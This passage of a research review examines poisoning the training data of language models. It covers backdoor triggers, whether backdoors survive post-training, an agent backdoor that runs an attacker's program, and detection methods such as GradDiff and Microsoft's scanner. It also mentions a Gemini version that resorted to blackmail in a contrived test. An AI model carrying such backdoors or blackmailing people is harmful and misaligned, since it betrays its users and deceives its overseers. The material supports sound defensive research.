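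The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the poisoned data doesn't show which of them predicts German. A model trained on the poison alone links German more to the task. The added examples contain the task without the German teacher's influence, so the name becomes the better predictor. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poison, and unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor. These were small models and purpose-built datasets, so the result doesn't mean that clean data is generally dangerous. But a curator who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could miss a backdoor that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

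Other researchers have tried to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compares three methods that do this with gradients, the signals that adjust a network during training. Some worked well for one combination of model and preference but failed for another, with no consistent explanation. All three also require the defender to know in advance which behaviour to trace. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identifies the same limitation in existing ways of preventing subliminal learning.

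*GhostBusters*, a November 2026 follow-up to Phantom Transfer by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, removes part of this obstacle. It uses the earlier team's poisoned and clean datasets to develop GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait without being told what to look for. This is an advance on filters that read one example at a time, but the test was controlled and used datasets built around a single hidden preference. A supplier's data could contain many harmless regularities, which the method might pick up instead of the planted trait.

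Knowing the trait isn't enough to filter out the poison. The informed judge in the original experiments knew exactly which subject to look for and still missed more than 94% of the poison. A curator who knows the trait can instead reject the dataset or have another model write new answers. Work on unwanted traits that nobody planted gives some support for writing new answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the fine-tuning data left both behaviours in place, while using answers from a different teacher model removed them.

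### Whether a larger corpus helps the attacker or the defender

Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models scale up, because the opportunities to insert malicious text grow in proportion to the corpus while the attacker's requirements stay nearly constant. Their experiments support the claim about the attacker's requirements. They didn't measure the growth in opportunities, which is a plausible assumption but depends on how the corpus grows. Adding more web pages or loosening the quality filters gives outsiders more chances to insert malicious text. Licensed books and new versions of pages the developer already had add far fewer.

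In justifying the publication of their results, the same team argues that the order of moves favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. An attacker can't revise a poisoned page in an old crawl to evade a detector invented years later. The defender loses some of this advantage when developers publish their filters, because an attacker can test text against them beforehand. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the pipeline, and survival didn't improve significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but the filters mostly judged the surrounding page, and an attacker would learn more from a filter aimed at the poison itself.

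The two sides of the argument can be put together in one formula. If $p$ is the inclusion probability under ordinary filtering and a separate poison filter has recall $r$, the number of pages an attacker must try is about

$$A = \frac{T}{p\,(1-r)}$$

With $T = 250$ and $p = 0.13\%$, a poison filter with 90% recall would raise the number of attempts the attacker needs from 190,000 to 1.9 million. Corpus size matters only if it changes a term in the formula. A larger corpus helps the attacker if building it means keeping a larger share of the web, which raises $p$, but it helps the defender if the larger training budget also pays for better screening, which raises $r$.

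Screening does get relatively cheaper. The following estimate is a new calculation, not a result from any of these papers. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a classifier takes about two. If a classifier with $c$ parameters reads all $D$ training tokens of a model with $N$ parameters, its share of the training cost is

$$\frac{2cD}{6ND} = \frac{c}{3N}$$

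A 1-billion-parameter classifier would add about 2.6% to the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model. A compute-optimal model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 750 billion parameters, and the same classifier would add only 0.04%. The defender could use a much larger classifier for the larger model and still devote a smaller share of compute to filtering.

The saving in compute depends on the model growing along with its data. Screening the same 15 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model would add about 4% to its training compute, although a developer can screen a corpus once and train many models on it. Raw crawls are also much larger than the corpus that developers keep. If the classifier had to read 20 tokens for each one kept, it would use about half as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter model, but less than 1% as much as training the 750-billion-parameter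 one. Running the filters that need little compute first avoids most of this extra work.

Recall may limit filtering more than cost does, because spending more doesn't guarantee that a filter will detect new kinds of poison. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, reading the examples cost little, but even the judge that had been told about the attack failed because individual examples contained no signal it could recognise. A larger corpus also makes defence harder when people have to investigate what a filter flags. If the corpus grows tenfold but still contains 2,500 poisoned documents, those documents are hidden among ten times as many false alarms.

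## Whether later training removes a backdoor

Poisoned data that gets past the filters can plant a backdoor, but post-training, which mostly uses data the developer has chosen, may remove it. If post-training reliably removed backdoors, mistakes in curating web text would matter much less. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have planted very different backdoors and measured their survival in different ways.

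Hubinger and colleagues raised the concern that later training might not remove a backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But the team planted them after pretraining, using much more malicious data than someone posting text on the web could expect to get into a training set.

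In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, meaning only a detectable difference from a clean model. Two were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt, and the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The third had no trigger and gave the model a general preference for certain products and false facts.

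The fourth attack was meant to make models answer harmful requests, and it failed. The models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before post-training, so post-training did not cause the failure.

The gibberish backdoor also persisted through post-training at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is a little over twice the amount of text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a similar backdoor. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but making a backdoor this crude survive post-training may take little more poison than planting it.

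### What clean training does

Souly and colleagues tested how well the language-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B survived further pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. One model lost its backdoor faster than another at first, but had kept more of it after 3,000 steps. They tested three mixtures, which are too few to reveal a rule but show that a backdoor's initial strength is a poor guide to how long it will last.

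In another run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. Each further drop of the same size then takes several times as much clean data as the one before, so ordinary pretraining could take a very long time to remove the backdoor.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Those mistakes soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger weakened slowly. A backdoor planted early in pretraining may therefore be harder to discover, because a tester is less likely to set it off by accident.

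Fine-tuning removed backdoors more effectively. When all the poison came at the start of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The researchers also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia.

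I would be impressed by the last result if the defenders hadn't known what to look for.

The team built those examples to counter one specific behaviour. But real safety training targets behaviour that developers foresee, and few would think to train against a sudden switch to German. The backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have been unusually shallow, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusted only a small part of the network.

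### A backdoor that survived the whole pipeline

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published the fullest test so far, which followed a backdoor from pretraining through every stage of building an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

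The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 tries | Range across runs | File path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries |
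|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 tries makes the rates look much higher, but it is a reasonable measure for an agent that may encounter the trigger many times. Results varied widely between runs, but with the file-path trigger, every 4-billion-parameter run had a higher success rate than every 1.7-billion-parameter run.

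Supervised fine-tuning brought this backdoor out instead of removing it. Before post-training, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on only 1.3% of file-path prompts. After fine-tuning, all three produced it on more than 80%, and the later stages barely changed the average. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the pretrained models not having learned the chat format used in the test. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore wrongly conclude that it is clean.

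Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of 300 requests without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on general benchmarks.

Poison written as ordinary prose also survived later training much better than poison that imitated chat transcripts. With the file-path trigger, the success rates at 4 billion parameters were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for transcripts. This makes filtering harder, because prose poison is more difficult to spot than transcripts.

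The post-training was small by commercial standards, with about 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Longer post-training might remove more of the backdoor. Many developers also train on higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of that phase on poison is unknown.

### Whether a few hundred documents are enough

In this corpus, 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, far more than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller numbers, running each setting once.

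| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Success in any of 32 tries, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0% in all five runs |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |

The 1.4% result, about 14 prompts in 1,000, came from a 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. The fair comparison is the 20.0% that the same setup reached with the full 500,000 documents, not the 92.7% for file paths. With 50,000 documents, the same model size reached only 0.8%, a reversal that the team attributes to noise.

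These results don't support the idea that a few hundred documents can plant a complex behaviour that survives post-training. They don't contradict the 250-document result either, because it concerned a simpler behaviour and models without post-training. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues', so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues'. With about the same amount of poisoned text, the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size, while the command backdoor barely appeared or didn't appear at all.

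The experiments can't show whether the smaller numbers of poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor or post-training removed it. In the most worrying case, the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues tested 250 documents and 500,000 but nothing in between, so the number needed could lie anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

The paper's claim that success rises with model size in every configuration is also too strong. With 50,000 documents, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The 20.8% rate was higher than in any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs that used the same trigger and ten times as much poison. Dilution may have played some part, because the models trained on corpora of different sizes, but single runs with such erratic results can't show whether it did.

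### Why larger models kept less of a planted preference

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They pretrained their models to prefer one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. They measured the preference by checking whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company or to an otherwise identical sentence favouring the competitor.

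At a 0.1% poison rate, pretraining raised the share of answers favouring the chosen company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and 19.0 points in the largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model, about 40% of the effect, and 2.6 points in the largest, about 14%. The 709-million-parameter model kept only 4% of the effect.

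At lower poison rates, larger models also kept a smaller share of the effect. At 0.001%, the smallest model kept about 60% and the largest about 21%. Some of the remaining effects were only a point or two, and the test had 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The two trends can both be true because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the backdoor's effect before and after fine-tuning, which isolates how much of it a model keeps. Hu and colleagues reported final success rates, which also depend on how well the model learned the backdoor in the first place. A larger model could lose a greater share of the backdoor's effect and still end up with the stronger backdoor.

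The two studies also examined different behaviours. Clean data, whether fine-tuning data or web text, may weaken a preference between well-known companies more than it weakens a response to a particular trigger. Neither study tested this, and their model sizes barely overlap.

Large models do not necessarily lose planted preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of preference, and it persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear relation between persistence and model size.

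### Checks on fine-tuning services

Later training can also introduce poison, especially when a company lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data. Bowen and colleagues recommend that companies have testers attack these services before release and build stronger safeguards as models grow. They also want researchers to find out why Gemma 2 went against the usual trend with size, since other developers could learn what to copy or avoid.

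The team's 2024 tests of OpenAI's service show why they wanted better safeguards. GPT-3.5 Turbo had no special check on fine-tuning, and the screening for GPT-4 blocked none of the team's datasets. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI screened the submitted data and then tested the finished model.

Those checks blocked all eight models trained on data containing harmful answers. They also blocked all four versions of GPT-4o mini trained on data containing hostile commentary about Joe Biden, but none of the four versions of GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's bias score was near the maximum. They blocked none of the eight models trained on the code backdoor. Most of these hadn't learned the backdoor, but one version of GPT-4o mini had learned it moderately well.

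Even when the checks blocked a poisoned model, they may not have been responding to the poison, since they also rejected GPT-4o mini both times the team trained it only on passages from books. Nearly all the blocking happened after training. The initial screening caught only one of the 24 poisoned datasets submitted for the two newer models, probably because a stricter threshold would have rejected too many harmless ones. These results describe the service in 2024, so they can't show what OpenAI's current checks would catch.

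### Finding and removing a backdoor directly

How well a defender can remove a backdoor depends heavily on what they already know about it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) covers the easiest case, in which the defender knows the trigger and how it enters a prompt. The method, weight orthogonalisation, edits the network so that its layers can no longer write along a chosen direction in the model's internal activity. If $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger, $p_\theta$ the poisoned model and $p_{\theta'}$ the repaired one, the aim is

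$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The repaired model should ignore the trigger and otherwise behave as before. Such a repair could help after someone discovers an attack, but a curator who suspects poisoning usually doesn't know the trigger.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) drops that requirement. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave safely when that trigger appears. Different backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, so removing the known one may also suppress the unknown one. The defender still has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. A defence built against harmful answers might not remove a backdoor that runs a command.

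In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without needing to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) presents it as a way to check models whose weights are public. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, and the scanner exploits this. According to TechRadar, it extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them as possible triggers. The ranking uses signs such as unusual attention patterns and, as The Hacker News (2026) reports, a collapse in the randomness of the model's output. Approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner does not always have to find the exact one.

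The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It doesn't repair the model, and AI News describes discarding a flagged model as the main recourse. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger would be a demanding test for the scanner. Paths that never appeared in the poisoned data activated that backdoor almost as well as paths that did, so there may be no single memorised string to recover.

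*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of detection techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade them. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself. A warning that doesn't identify the trigger or the behaviour it causes can still help someone choose between downloaded models, but it is much less useful to a developer who has just paid for a large pretraining run and needs to know what to fix.

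Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This would measure persistence at a scale outside researchers can't afford. It would also provide a realistic test of detection methods, because developers would know which backdoors they had planted. In the meantime, developers can limit the damage from a backdoor they have missed by running agents in a sandbox with few permissions and requiring human approval for risky commands.
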